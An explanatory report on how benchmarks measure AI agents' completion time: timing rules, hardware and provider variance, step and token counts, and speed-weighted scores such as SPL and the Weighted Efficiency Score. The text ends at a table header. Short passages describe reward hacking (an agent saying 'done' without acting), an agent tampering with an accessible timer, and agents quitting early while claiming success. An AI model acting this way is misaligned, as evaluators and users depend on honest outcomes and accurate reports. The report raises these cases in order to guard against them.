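# Measuring How Fast AI Agents Finish Tasks: Completion Time in the Evaluation of Language-Model Agents

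## What does it mean for an AI agent to finish a task quickly?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns, calling tools such as a web search, a file editor or a mouse and keyboard, reading the results, and deciding what to do next. Its completion time runs from when it receives the task to the end of its work. Researchers test agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Most score only whether the agent succeeded.

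*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compares how benchmarks for screen-operating agents treat time. WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, records no timing. OSWorld, whose tasks run on a real desktop computer, logs the total running time but counts a late action the same as a timely one. MiniWoB++, a set of small browser exercises from 2018, is an early exception because by default it gives a smaller reward for a later success. Most researchers who published results on it switched to a pass-or-fail reward, which removed this penalty.

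### One task from request to result

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants two paragraphs of a document double-spaced. To see the screen and move the mouse, the language model needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps its history and runs its actions.

The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request and a list of available actions. The model generates a short piece of reasoning and then an instruction to drag the mouse across the two paragraphs. The harness performs the drag, waits for the screen to redraw, takes a new screenshot and adds it to the history. The new screenshot shows the text highlighted, and the model generates an instruction to open the paragraph menu. In the next round the model selects "Double" and confirms, and in the round after that it saves the file. Finally, it writes a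 reply to the user with no action attached, which the harness treats as the end of the task.

Each round of observing, calling the model and acting is a step, so this run took five steps, the last of them without an action. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, write the same loop as a rule for how the history grows. In slightly simplified form:

$$H_{i+1} = H_i \,\|\, z_i \,\|\, o_i$$

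Here $H_i$ is the history before the model's $i$-th call, $z_i$ is what the model writes (reasoning, message, tool calls), $o_i$ is what the tools return, and the double bar means "followed by". One response may contain several tool calls, so the number of actions in a step can vary. A benchmark that lets the agent open the menu, pick "Double" and save in a single response will count fewer steps than one that requires a separate response for each click.

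The boundary between model and harness is easy to lose because products blur it. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the documentation of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, for a compact version: Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Anyone who evaluates an agent therefore evaluates the two working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, and that goes for completion time too. The same model in a different harness may get different screenshots or different tools, and need more steps or fewer. (Anthropic also uses the term "evaluation harness" for separate software that hands out the tasks, records the runs and grades them.)

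An agent can also finish a task without succeeding at it. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. In the document example, the outcome is the line spacing in the saved file. Timing ends when the agent stops, even if the file is wrong, so a completion time means little without a check of the outcome.

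### Completion time as a sum

In the ordinary agent loop the parts of a step cannot overlap. As *SPORK* (2026) explains, a tool call cannot start until the model has finished writing it, and the model cannot write anything further until the result has come back and it has read it. The durations therefore add up:

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( R_i + G_i + U_i + W_i \right)$$

$T$ is the completion time and $n$ is the number of steps. In step $i$, $R_i$ is the time the model takes to read its prompt (prefill), and $G_i$ is the time it takes to generate its response (decode). $U_i$ is tool time, and $W_i$ is any other waiting, such as for a page to load or for a person to approve an action.

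Models read and write text in tokens, pieces of about a word or less, so generation time is the number of tokens written divided by the model's speed in tokens per second. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) models an agent's time similarly. Model time is the delay before the first token appears plus the time to produce the rest of the output. Tool time is the duration of one call multiplied by the number of calls, summed over the tools. This sum assumes that the calls run one after another. If a harness runs three searches at once, the step lasts only as long as the slowest search.

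Some round figures, invented for the arithmetic, show how the sum behaves. Suppose that in every step of the document task the model reads for 1 second and then writes 100 tokens at 50 tokens per second, which takes 2 seconds. Each action takes half a second, and the screen needs another 1.5 seconds to settle. A step with an action then lasts 5 seconds and the closing reply lasts 3, so the whole task takes

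$$4 \times 5 + 3 = 23 \text{ seconds.}$$

Doubling the speed at which the model writes would cut generation from 2 seconds to 1 in each of the five steps. The total would drop from 23 seconds to 18, a reduction of much less than half. An agent that knew the keyboard shortcut for double spacing could skip the menu and save one step, which would also bring the total to 18 seconds. A misplaced click would add 10 seconds, because the agent would need one step to undo it and another to try again.

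The reading time and the number of tokens per step given above can vary. Reading time can grow over a long task because the prompt includes the whole history, unless the system that runs the model caches its earlier reading. The number of tokens per step depends on the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers or acts. More effort lengthens each step but may reduce the number of steps, so the total time may rise or fall.

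The speed that a model's provider advertises is therefore a poor guide to an agent's speed. The usual figures are the time to the first token and the time for each token after it. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) notes that these figures leave out the time when the harness is processing the model's output or waiting for a tool. That time accounts for 8 seconds of the 23-second run.

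### Four quantities that go by the name of efficiency

Papers on "efficient" agents may mean any of four things:

- Wall-clock time is the time that passes on a real clock, including model calls, tool calls and waiting.
- Simulated time is time kept by the test environment, in which each action has a set duration.
- The number of steps leaves clocks out of it.
- Tokens, or the money they cost, measure the computing that the agent consumes. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, note that evaluators typically estimate cost from the tokens a model reads and writes, since most providers charge by them.

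These measures can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Suppose agent A does the document task in the five steps above, but with a higher reasoning effort, so it writes 600 tokens per step instead of 100. Agent B writes 100 tokens per step but clicks in the wrong place a few times, so it needs nine steps. All other durations are unchanged. The test environment adds 2 simulated seconds to the clock for each action and none for thinking. Each prompt holds 4,000 tokens, and the provider charges $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written.

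| Quantity | Agent A | Agent B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 73 s | 43 s | B |
| Simulated time | 8 s | 16 s | A |
| Steps | 5 | 9 | A |
| Tokens written | 3,000 | 900 | B |
| Money | 3.5 cents | about 4.1 cents | A |

Agent B finishes 30 seconds before Agent A in wall-clock time but takes more steps. It writes less than a third as many tokens and still costs more, because the model reads its prompt nine times and each reading is billed. None of these rankings is robust. For example, if B had needed sixteen steps, A would have finished first.

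The ranking in simulated time depends on the test's rule that thinking takes no simulated time. *ARE* (2025) describes a simulated phone, with apps for messages, contacts and a calendar, where the simulation clock advances while the agent thinks. If each second of thinking took one simulated second, A would finish in 73 simulated seconds and B in 43, so B would be ahead again. A figure in simulated time should therefore be reported with the test's rule for counting thinking time.

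Step counts and simulated time are useful measures in their own right. A crowded server can double an agent's wall-clock time even if the agent hasn't changed, but it doesn't affect the number of steps. Simulated time makes some tests practical. If a task requires the agent to wait until tomorrow for a colleague's answer, a simulated clock can jump ahead to the answer. *The Agent Board* (2026) describes a test in which a day of waiting takes minutes of real time. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports score, time and money separately for each agent tested, so readers can choose which measure to go by.

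The table doesn't show whether 43 seconds is fast. Judging that requires a human reference, meaning the number of steps or the time a person needs for the same task. Abhyankar and colleagues recorded the fewest steps a person would consider necessary for each task in OSWorld. If the reference for the document task were four actions, agent A would match it and agent B would take twice as many.

### Agent speed, program speed and time horizon

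When an agent writes software, the time it takes to write the program is different from the time the program takes to run. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a company's customer records. One agent spends 2 minutes writing a program that takes a minute to run. Another spends 20 minutes writing one that runs in a second. The first agent has the shorter completion time, but the second saves the user time overall if the program runs at least 19 times. Tests that ask for optimised programs usually score the program's running time and ignore the agent's completion time. If an agent runs its program to test it, though, the time it spends waiting is part of its completion time and counts as tool time in the sum above.

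People more often misunderstand the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour time horizon therefore refers to how long the tasks typically take humans, not how long the model works or how long it needs to finish them.

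METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and records which ones it completes. A logistic curve relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, falling in an S-shape from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The calculation doesn't include how long the agent takes, so two agents that solve exactly the same tasks have the same time horizon, even if one takes five minutes per task and the other takes all night.

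Human hours are used here to measure how difficult a task is. One of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), describes the quantity as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Because the labour is serial, METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR does not report how long the agents themselves take, because that varies greatly with the company that runs the model and with the exact set-up.

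The same human timing can serve two purposes. If a person needs 30 minutes for a task, a speed test checks whether the agent finished in less time, while a time-horizon study uses the 30 minutes as a measure of the task's difficulty and records only whether the agent completed it.

### Who needs speed, and what happens when it earns points

Speed most obviously benefits a user who is waiting for the agent. Mohammadi and colleagues write that long waits spoil the experience and erode trust in the system, and that which delay matters depends on the situation. Someone watching the screen notices how soon the first words appear, while someone who has left the agent to work in the background cares about when the whole result arrives.

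Deadlines change the value of speed. If a form is due at noon, finishing at 9:00 is worth little more than finishing at 11:30, and finishing at 12:10 may be worth nothing. Testers can also put the agent under time pressure by giving it a deadline, a shrinking time allowance or an instruction to hurry. *AgentTime* (2026) adds a requested duration at the end of each prompt. This creates time pressure when the requested duration is shorter than the agent would otherwise take.

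Some environments have unannounced deadlines. Chen and Wang describe interfaces that keep changing while the agent deliberates. For example, a login code expires, or a banner appears at the top of a page and pushes the button down. A click based on an earlier screenshot can be wrong by the time the agent makes it. In these environments, slowness can make an agent fail a task even if the benchmark doesn't measure time.

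Computing also costs money. A provider may charge for every token, and a rented machine costs more the longer the agent uses it. Aggarwal and colleagues consider speed and cost a key barrier to the wide use of agents that operate computers.

All these people want the task done sooner, but a benchmark can only reward a measurement that stands in for this. Raising the measured score without serving the task's purpose is called metric gaming, or reward hacking. For example, an agent that replied "done" to the document request after a single step would record a very short completion time without changing the paragraphs. METR has human reviewers check suspicious runs for such behaviour before it publishes a time horizon.

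Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target. Completion time is a fair sign of useful speed as long as nobody rewards it. Once developers select or train agents for short times, the shortest times may come from runs that skipped saving the file or checking that the save had worked.

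## How is an agent's completion time measured?

To time an agent, a tester has to decide when the clock starts, when it stops and what counts in between. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026) states its rules for all three. It gives coding agents 153 tasks on phone apps, such as adding a feature or fixing a crash.

### Starting and stopping the clock

This benchmark measures the time from when the agent's process starts to when it ends. That includes everything the agent does, such as model calls, tool calls, code edits and any trial builds of the app. If the app doesn't compile, the agent gets up to five attempts to repair it, and these count too. After the agent has finished, the benchmark installs the app on an emulated phone and operates its screens to check the requested behaviour, which doesn't count towards the agent's time.

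Tests that time single model calls need more precise timing rules. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) starts the clock when it sends a request to a hosted model and stops it when the response is complete, so the measured time includes network delay. For a model on the tester's own machine, the clock starts when generation begins. The test sends one warm-up request before each session because the first request is often slower than the rest. *Held While Waiting* (2026) discards its first call to each service because that call includes the time to set up a secure connection. In its measurements from September 2026, the median model call took 4.23 seconds and the median tool call took 0.97 seconds. The network round trip between the tester's computer and the model took about 200 milliseconds, so a run of fifty calls would include about 10 seconds of delay not caused by the agent.

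The test software should time the agent, as AgentTime does with its external timer. A model's own estimate of how long it worked can't replace this measurement, and an agent could tamper with a timer it can access.

Splitting the total into model time and tool time is harder than measuring the total. AgentRace's *Bugs/Features*, a page of odd behaviour found while comparing agent frameworks, reports that AgentScope's image and audio tools call OpenAI models themselves. Part of the tool time is therefore also model time, and adding the two counts that part twice.

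One run is rarely enough, because the same agent may take a different route the next time. *OpenHarmony Bench* puts each agent through the full set of tasks three times. It averages the time over all 153 tasks within each run and then averages the three results. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, ran most models eight times through 570 office-type tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases. He also gives a formula for how uncertain the measured spread between runs still is after $R$ runs:

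$$\text{relative error of the standard deviation} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(R-1)}}$$

The error is about 27% with eight runs and 50% with three. Roig applies the formula to accuracy. The formula assumes roughly bell-shaped results, which completion times usually aren't, so the real uncertainty is probably larger for times.

### Why times from different set-ups don't compare

*OpenHarmony Bench* warns against comparing its completion times with those from any other environment. Its times include work on the local machine, so they vary with the hardware, the load on the build server and the state of the file system and the emulator. In its own environment, the agent took an average of 1,936 seconds per task with the model GLM-5.2 and 394 seconds with Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, at similar completion rates (58% and 56%). Load on the build server is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but some of it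 may come from the model companies' servers rather than the models.

The same model can take different amounts of time on different hardware. Roig ran several models on two kinds of hardware, and one large Qwen3 model averaged 87 seconds per task on servers with AMD chips and 72 seconds on a server with Intel chips. Its accuracy (88%) and the number of tokens it wrote (just over 800) were almost the same on both. Roig doesn't attribute the difference to the chips, because the Intel server also had faster disks and he had tuned neither system for speed. He advises comparing times only between models on the same hardware under the same configuration. His own data don't fully meet this standard, because he had to use different versions of the serving software for different models, even on the same platform.

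A further problem with hosted models is that the tester can't see or control the hardware. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) sent the same questions to several providers every hour for five days in July 2025. The response time of Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from 2024 hosted by Together AI, ranged from 6.5 to 450 seconds. On one day it was faster than the much smaller Llama-3.1-70B.

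The amount of variation differed by model and by where the requests came from. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was under 4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For Llama-3.1-70B it was 135% when the requests came from Wisconsin and 43% when they came from South Carolina. Paying for priority treatment cut GPT-4o's average time from 9.4 seconds to 5.1 and also made its times less variable. These models are old now, but the likely causes of the variation remain. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists queuing, the provider's batching of requests, and network delay among the factors that affect a hosted model's response time.

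The speed of tools can be just as unpredictable. Bian and colleagues also profiled an agent that answers questions by browsing live websites. Fetching and reading a page took about 6 seconds at the median, but some pages took much longer, and web access made up as much as 53.7% of the running time. A slow conference website would therefore increase the agent's measured completion time.

A published completion time of 40 seconds is hard to interpret without the date, the provider, the service tier and the machine. The safest way to compare two agents' speed is to alternate their runs over the same hours on the same machine, so that congestion affects both.

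### Where the time goes: two desktop agents on 39 tasks

The double-spacing task from the beginning of this report took an agent 12 minutes. Abhyankar and colleagues estimate that a person with basic computer skills should need less than 30 seconds. To find out what takes agents so long, they timed every part of every step for two agents on 39 of OSWorld's 369 desktop tasks.

The first agent, Agent S2, first looks up similar past tasks. Then, at each step, it takes a screenshot and prompts a large model (GPT-4.1) to plan the next action. A small vision model turns the plan into screen coordinates (grounding). The harness performs the action, and the large model reflects on whether it worked. The other agent, GTA1, skips the reflection. It prompts a large model (o3) for several candidate plans in parallel, then uses another call to choose one. S2 could take at most 50 steps per task and GTA1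 at most 100.

| Share of task time | Agent S2 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 53.5% | 74.6% |
| Reflection | 33.6% | – |
| Judging | – | 22.5% |
| Grounding | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Looking up past tasks | 3.1% | – |
| Screenshots | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Mouse and keyboard actions | 1.6% | 0.7% |

Both agents spend close to 90% or more of their time on calls to large models that plan or check an action. Clicking and typing take almost no time, so speeding them up would save only seconds in a run that lasts most of an hour.

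The calls also get slower as the history in the prompt grows, because reading the prompt takes most of the time in a planning, judging or reflection call. Steps late in a task took up to three times as long as steps at the start. Both agents ran on models from 2025, and better caching of the history would reduce this slowdown, so the exact factor may not apply to newer systems.

The form in which the agent receives the screen also affects completion time. S2 can work from a screenshot alone or from a screenshot plus an accessibility tree, a text list of everything in the window. The list took 3 to 26 seconds to produce and made every later prompt longer. In a sample of one task per application, adding the list cut an image-editing task from 49 steps to 17 but raised a spreadsheet task from 14 steps to the limit of 50.

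Misplaced clicks wasted a lot of GTA1's time. In 23% of its failures, the plan was right but the grounding model kept giving the wrong coordinates, and the agent repeated the step. In a task to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome, the planner correctly chose to open the list of search engines in the settings, but the grounding model kept giving coordinates in the row of tabs. That loop took 18 steps and 27 minutes and cost $8.47. The run had ten loops, which together took up 72 of its 100 steps.

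Abhyankar and colleagues then looked systematically for loops in failed runs of more than 50 steps. They counted two consecutive steps as part of a loop if they met at least two of four criteria: similar plans, similar actions, clicks within 50 pixels of each other, and nearly identical screenshots. Loops from grounding errors made up 66% of the steps. The agent escaped a loop and continued 54% of the time. Otherwise it abandoned its approach or reached the step limit.

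The grounding model is quick, but its mistakes cause loops in which the slow models run again, so the table understates how much time grounding adds. When the researchers adjusted the shares for steps that grounding failures had caused, grounding rose from 2% of GTA1's time to 12%, and planning fell from 75% to 67%.

### How the human step sequences were made

For their human reference, Abhyankar and colleagues wrote a minimal sequence of actions for each of the 369 OSWorld tasks. Most tasks come with a source, such as a forum answer that explains how to change a browser setting. Two computer science graduate students translated each source into the actions that OSWorld allows. Where the source was missing or unclear, they worked out the steps themselves and compared the result with OSWorld's reference solution. They allowed keyboard shortcuts but avoided scripts outside the operating-system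 tasks unless the source used one, because a typical user wouldn't write a script to edit a spreadsheet. The students checked each other's work, performed the final sequence for every task in OSWorld's virtual machine, and confirmed that it passed.

The result is the shortest route that two careful people could find, and an agent may find a shorter one. It is a count of actions, so it doesn't measure how many seconds a person needs.

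Every task has two versions of the sequence. The single-action version counts each click or keystroke command as one step. The grouped version combines actions into one step if a person could correctly choose all of them from the same screenshot, such as clicking on a cell, typing a formula and filling the column. Spreadsheet tasks average 13.2 steps in the single-action version and 4.5 in the grouped version. In Chrome, where a click often opens something new, the averages are 5.8 and 4.3.

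The paper's best-known result is that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. That range comes from dividing the best agent's success rate by its Weighted Efficiency Score, which also penalizes steps wasted on failed tasks, so it isn't a direct comparison of the agent's step count with the human one.

### When can steps stand in for time?

Counting steps instead of seconds avoids the effect of server load, but agents with different harnesses can take a similar number of steps and very different amounts of time. In one task from the latency study, creating a user account with access to a single folder, S2 took 50 steps and GTA1 took 54. S2 needed over 40 minutes and GTA1 almost twice that, because GTA1's steps contain several planning calls and a judging call.

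Within one agent the match is better, but long runs take longer than their step counts suggest. Suppose that the first step lasts $s$ seconds and that later steps lengthen evenly until the 50th lasts $3s$. The even growth is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic. A run of $n$ steps then takes

$$T(n) = s\left(n + \frac{n(n-1)}{49}\right)$$

Ten steps take about $11.8s$ and fifty take $100s$. Five times the steps cost about 8.4 times the time.

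A step count is a fair substitute for completion time when the runs are of similar length and use the same model, harness, reasoning effort, screen description format and number of actions per step. A developer who has changed one thing about an agent can use it to check whether the agent now takes a more direct route, but it isn't suitable for ranking different products.

Token counts are also an imperfect measure of time, especially across different set-ups. *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026), a study of several models working together on programming tasks, found that output length and wall-clock time correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 within each set-up, but at 0.87 across set-ups. One of the models wrote about twice as many tokens per second as the other. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without a harness on mathematics and science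 questions. On one set of mathematics problems, adding the OpenCode harness to a Qwen model cut the output by 25% but lengthened the runs by 50%.

### Agents against people

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) recorded human times for 2,910 tasks, each involving one part of a web page, such as a date picker or a slider. A person performed every task twice, and the researchers kept the shorter attempt. The human average was 4.8 seconds and 2.7 steps. The researchers compared each agent's successful runs with the human times for the same tasks. The fastest configuration, GPT-5.4 mini working from screenshots with numbered labels on the buttons, averaged 14.2 seconds, 3.7 times the human time. The slowest, GPT-5 mini with plain screenshots, averaged 71.8 seconds, 21.5 times the human time.

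"Fastest" here means the shortest time in seconds. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, working from an accessibility tree, was slightly slower at 14.5 seconds, but the ratio of its time to the person's was slightly lower, at 3.6, because the tasks it solved also took the person a little longer. On a harder set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, took 9.5 times as long as a person.

Agents look much better when they are compared with people by number of steps. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) tested five agents on simulated business software. The agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones. The human reference is less demanding than OSWorld's, since these people had never used the applications before and completed only 61% of the complex tasks, while the agents completed between 9% and 19%. The lower ratio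 on complex tasks is weak evidence that agents are more efficient there, because it may partly reflect which tasks they finished.

The human results in *UI-CUBE* also show that tasks with more steps don't always take longer. People averaged 73 steps on copy-and-paste tasks and 34 on stock-keeping tasks in a copy of SAP, but both kinds of task took them about three minutes.

Packing several actions into one step distorts the ratios further. Browser-Use, one of the harnesses in Guan and colleagues' study, can carry out up to four actions after a single model call and counts them as one step. The limit of 20 steps therefore allows it up to 80 actions, while the other harnesses get 20. If a person completes a task in eight clicks and the agent makes the same eight clicks in two steps, its ratio is 0.25, and it appears four times as efficient as the person. An agent could also make six wrong clicks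 and still match the human count. The grouped sequences for OSWorld allow a fairer comparison, as long as the agent's actions are grouped by the same rule.

Packing several actions into one step saves model calls, but it doesn't necessarily shorten completion time. With Gemini 3 Flash, Browser-Use, which packs actions, averaged 32.6 seconds per solved task, against 21.5 seconds for the same model with one action per step and an accessibility tree. Browser-Use solved more tasks (95% against 90%), so the two averages cover slightly different sets, though the human times for the two sets were almost equal.

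### Long tails, timeouts and averages over successes

Most agent runs take a moderate time, but a few take very long, for instance because the agent gets stuck in a loop or the server is congested. These slow runs raise the mean well above the typical time. GPT-5 mini's mean was 71.8 seconds, but its median was 41.4 seconds. A user who wants to know what to expect needs the median and a measure of the slow runs, such as the 90th percentile, the time within which nine out of ten runs finish. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* recommends publishing the 50th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles.

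Long tails matter most when a test has a time limit. *FORCE-Bench* (2026) tests agents on financial work. In its research tasks on company performance, the agents from three providers averaged between 91 and 109 seconds per question, with 90th percentiles between 172 and 194 seconds. Their scores dropped steeply under a 60-second limit. On shorter business briefs, where nine out of ten runs finished within 106 seconds, a 300-second limit made no meaningful difference. A tight limit measures speed as well as ability, and with hosted models, a busy server can delay a correct answer until it misses the limit and counts as a failure.

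A timeout also hides how long the stopped runs would have taken. Suppose eight of ten runs take 20, 22, 25, 27, 30, 35, 40 and 60 seconds, and the tester stops the other two at 120 seconds. If the tester records those two as 120, the mean is about 50 seconds. If they had instead run to completion and taken 300 and 900 seconds, the mean would have been about 146. The median is 32.5 seconds in both cases because it depends only on the middle runs. It stays reliable as long as the limit cuts off fewer than half of the runs.

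*OpenHarmony Bench* and Zhou and colleagues include failed attempts in their average times. *OpenHarmony Bench* points out that this makes an agent that fails early look fast. AgentRace observed a case of this in LangChain, a framework for building agents, which sometimes read a file, returned its contents as the answer and stopped.

Averaging over only the successful runs removes early failures but introduces a different bias, because weak agents tend to succeed on quick tasks. In *ComponentBench*, the small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B averaged 15.5 seconds per success, barely slower than the fastest configuration, but it solved only 12.6% of the tasks, while the fastest configuration solved 74.7%. A person needed an average of 2.4 seconds for the tasks that UI-TARS solved and 3.9 seconds for those that the fastest configuration solved. UI-TARS took 6.5 times as long as the person on the tasks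 it solved.

An invented example with six short tasks and four long ones shows how strong the effect can be. Agent A solves all ten, taking 1 minute for each short task and 10 minutes for each long one. Agent B solves each short task in 2 minutes but fails all the long ones.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 10 | 6 |
| Mean time over successful runs | 4.6 min | 2 min |
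| Mean over all runs, if B quits each long task after 1 minute | 4.6 min | 1.6 min |
| Mean over all runs, if B works on each long task until a 30-minute limit | 4.6 min | 13.2 min |
| Mean over the tasks that both solved | 1 min | 2 min |
| Solved within 1 minute | 6 | 0 |
| Solved within 2 minutes | 6 | 6 |
| Solved within 10 minutes | 10 | 6 |

Averaged over successful runs, B looks more than twice as fast as A, although B took twice as long on every task that both solved. Including the failures doesn't fix this, because B's average then depends on how soon it gives up and on the time limit the tester set. The mean over the tasks that both solved ranks the agents correctly but leaves out the long tasks, which only A solved. Counting the tasks solved within each time limit avoids having to decide how to average the failures, and B is not ahead at any time limit.

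## How can speed and success be combined in one score?

Counting the tasks that an agent solves within a time limit already combines speed and success, because a task earns its point only if the agent solves it in time. For $n$ tasks and a deadline $D$, the score is

$$\text{success by } D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,[T_i \le D]$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if the agent solved task $i$ and 0 if it failed, $T_i$ is its completion time, and the square bracket is 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

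Any score that combines speed and success implies an exchange rate between them, or how much success an agent can give up for a given gain in speed and still score the same. With a deadline, this rate is extreme, because finishing early earns nothing extra and finishing one second late counts as failing the task. That suits a form due at noon, but not a user who just wants the result soon.

The choice of deadline can also decide the ranking. Suppose a fast agent solves five of ten tasks in 30 seconds each, and a careful agent solves eight in 90 seconds each. With a one-minute deadline the fast agent wins five to zero, and with a two-minute deadline the careful one wins eight to five. A tester who doesn't want to pick one deadline can average the score over all deadlines from zero to some maximum $D_{\max}$. Each success then earns $1 - T/D_{\max}$, so its value falls steadily with time instead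 of dropping to zero at a single deadline. The tester still has to choose $D_{\max}$, though, and that choice can also change the ranking. With a maximum of two minutes the fast agent gets 3.75 points and the careful one 2. With ten minutes they get 4.75 and 6.8.

A single deadline for all tasks is also too generous for short tasks or too strict for long ones. Dividing the human reference time by the agent's time avoids this by putting short and long tasks on the same scale.

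### Success weighted by path length

The best-known score of this kind comes from robot navigation. Anderson, Chang and colleagues proposed Success weighted by Path Length (SPL) in 2018, in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, for agents that have to find their way to a goal:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ \ell_i)}$$

$N$ is the number of attempts, $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. A robot sent to the kitchen gets 1 for that attempt if it arrives by the shortest path, 0.5 if it arrives by a path twice as long, and 0 if it never arrives.

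SPL equals the success rate multiplied by the average efficiency of the successful attempts. Doubling the success rate is therefore worth as much as halving the length of every successful path. An agent that succeeds six times in ten with paths twice as long as necessary scores 0.30, and so does one that succeeds three times in ten by the shortest path. Few users would be indifferent between the two if a failure meant doing the task themselves. (Recipe2Plan, a test of cooking schedules, also multiplies success by efficiency.)

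SPL does not count the time an agent spends on failed attempts. A robot that fails after a minute and one that fails after an hour both score 0.

### The Weighted Efficiency Score

Abhyankar and colleagues built their score for desktop agents to cover failures as well. It starts from the same kind of ratio, with human steps $h_t$ and agent steps $a_t$ for each task $t$, and then multiplies the result by a penalty for long failures:

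$$\text{WES}^{+} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\,\frac{h_t}{a_t} \qquad\qquad \text{WES} = \text{WES}^{+}\left(1 - \frac{\bar a_{\text{fail}}}{S}\right)$$

$\bar a_{\text{fail}}$ is the average number of steps in the failed runs, and $S$ is the maximum number of steps the agent may take. If an agent uses all $S$ steps in every failed run, the multiplier is 0.

Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks with a cap of 50 steps per task, and both take twice as many steps as a human on each task they solve. Agent A solves six tasks and uses all 50 steps on each of the other four. Agent B solves four and gives up after 5 steps on each of the other six.

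| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 6 | 4 |
| WES⁺ | 6 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.30 | 4 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.20 |
| Average steps per failure | 50 | 5 |
| Multiplier | 1 − 50/50 = 0 | 1 − 5/50 = 0.9 |
| WES | 0 | 0.18 |

Agent A solved 50% more tasks than B at the same pace but scored zero. It would have scored zero even if it had solved nine tasks and failed only one, at the cap, because the average covers only the failed runs. Abhyankar and colleagues write that a multiplier of 1 means an agent solves most tasks or fails very quickly. The formula reflects only how quickly the agent fails, because the number of failures doesn't affect the multiplier.

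The result depends heavily on this detail. If the penalty spread the failed steps over all ten tasks, A's multiplier would be 1 − 200/500 = 0.6 and B's would be 1 − 30/500 = 0.94. The scores would then be almost tied, at 0.18 and 0.19.

The score has two other weaknesses. First, raising the cap can raise the score of an agent whose behavior has not changed. An agent whose failures average 40 steps keeps 20% of its WES⁺ under a cap of 50 and 60% under a cap of 100. Abhyankar and colleagues consider it fairest to use each agent's own cap, because a higher cap also lets an agent waste more steps. Second, the ratio has no upper limit, unlike the one in SPL. If an agent used one script to do a spreadsheet task that takes a human 13 steps, that task would count as much as 13 successes at human pace.

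### When is it right to reward giving up?

The Weighted Efficiency Score's trade-off between speed and success implies a minimum chance of success at which further work on a task is worthwhile. Suppose agent B could keep working on one of its six failed tasks up to the cap, and that a success would again take twice the human steps. If it succeeds, its score rises from 0.18 to 0.225. If it fails, its failures then average 12.5 steps and its score drops to 0.15. Continuing therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of success is above 40%. Under SPL or a plain success rate, any chance of success would justify continuing.

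A threshold like this makes sense if someone else can take over the unfinished tasks. Suppose every task in the example has a human reference of 5 steps and each agent step takes 10 seconds. Agent A then works for 43 minutes on the ten tasks and leaves four undone, while Agent B works for 12 minutes and leaves six. If a person does the rest, using B saves about 32 minutes of waiting but leaves the person two more tasks. If a minute of waiting counts the same as a minute of the person's work, B is the better choice as long as the person needs less than 16 minutes per task, and a five-step task takes far less than that.

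Giving up early only helps the user if the agent reports that it has given up. An agent that gives up after 5 steps and claims success leaves the user to discover the failure later, yet the Weighted Efficiency Score treats it the same as an agent that asks for help. Giving up early is also the right choice when the task is impossible or when further attempts could do damage, for instance by changing more and more settings.

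If an agent works overnight on faults that nobody else has time to fix, its extra steps matter little and every solved task is a gain. Scoring agent A at zero would then lead a buyer to choose the wrong agent. The score also can't distinguish good judgement from a habit of quitting, since agent B might have solved three of its six failed tasks with ten more steps. When an agent should stop depends on how much correctness it loses by stopping, so testers need to know what the abandoned runs would have achieved.

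### Results for 16 desktop agents

Abhyankar and colleagues applied the score to the published runs of 16 agents on all 369 OSWorld tasks. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Each agent has one score against the single-action human sequences and another against the grouped ones. These are seven of the sixteen:

| Agent | Step cap | Success | WES, single actions | WES, grouped actions |
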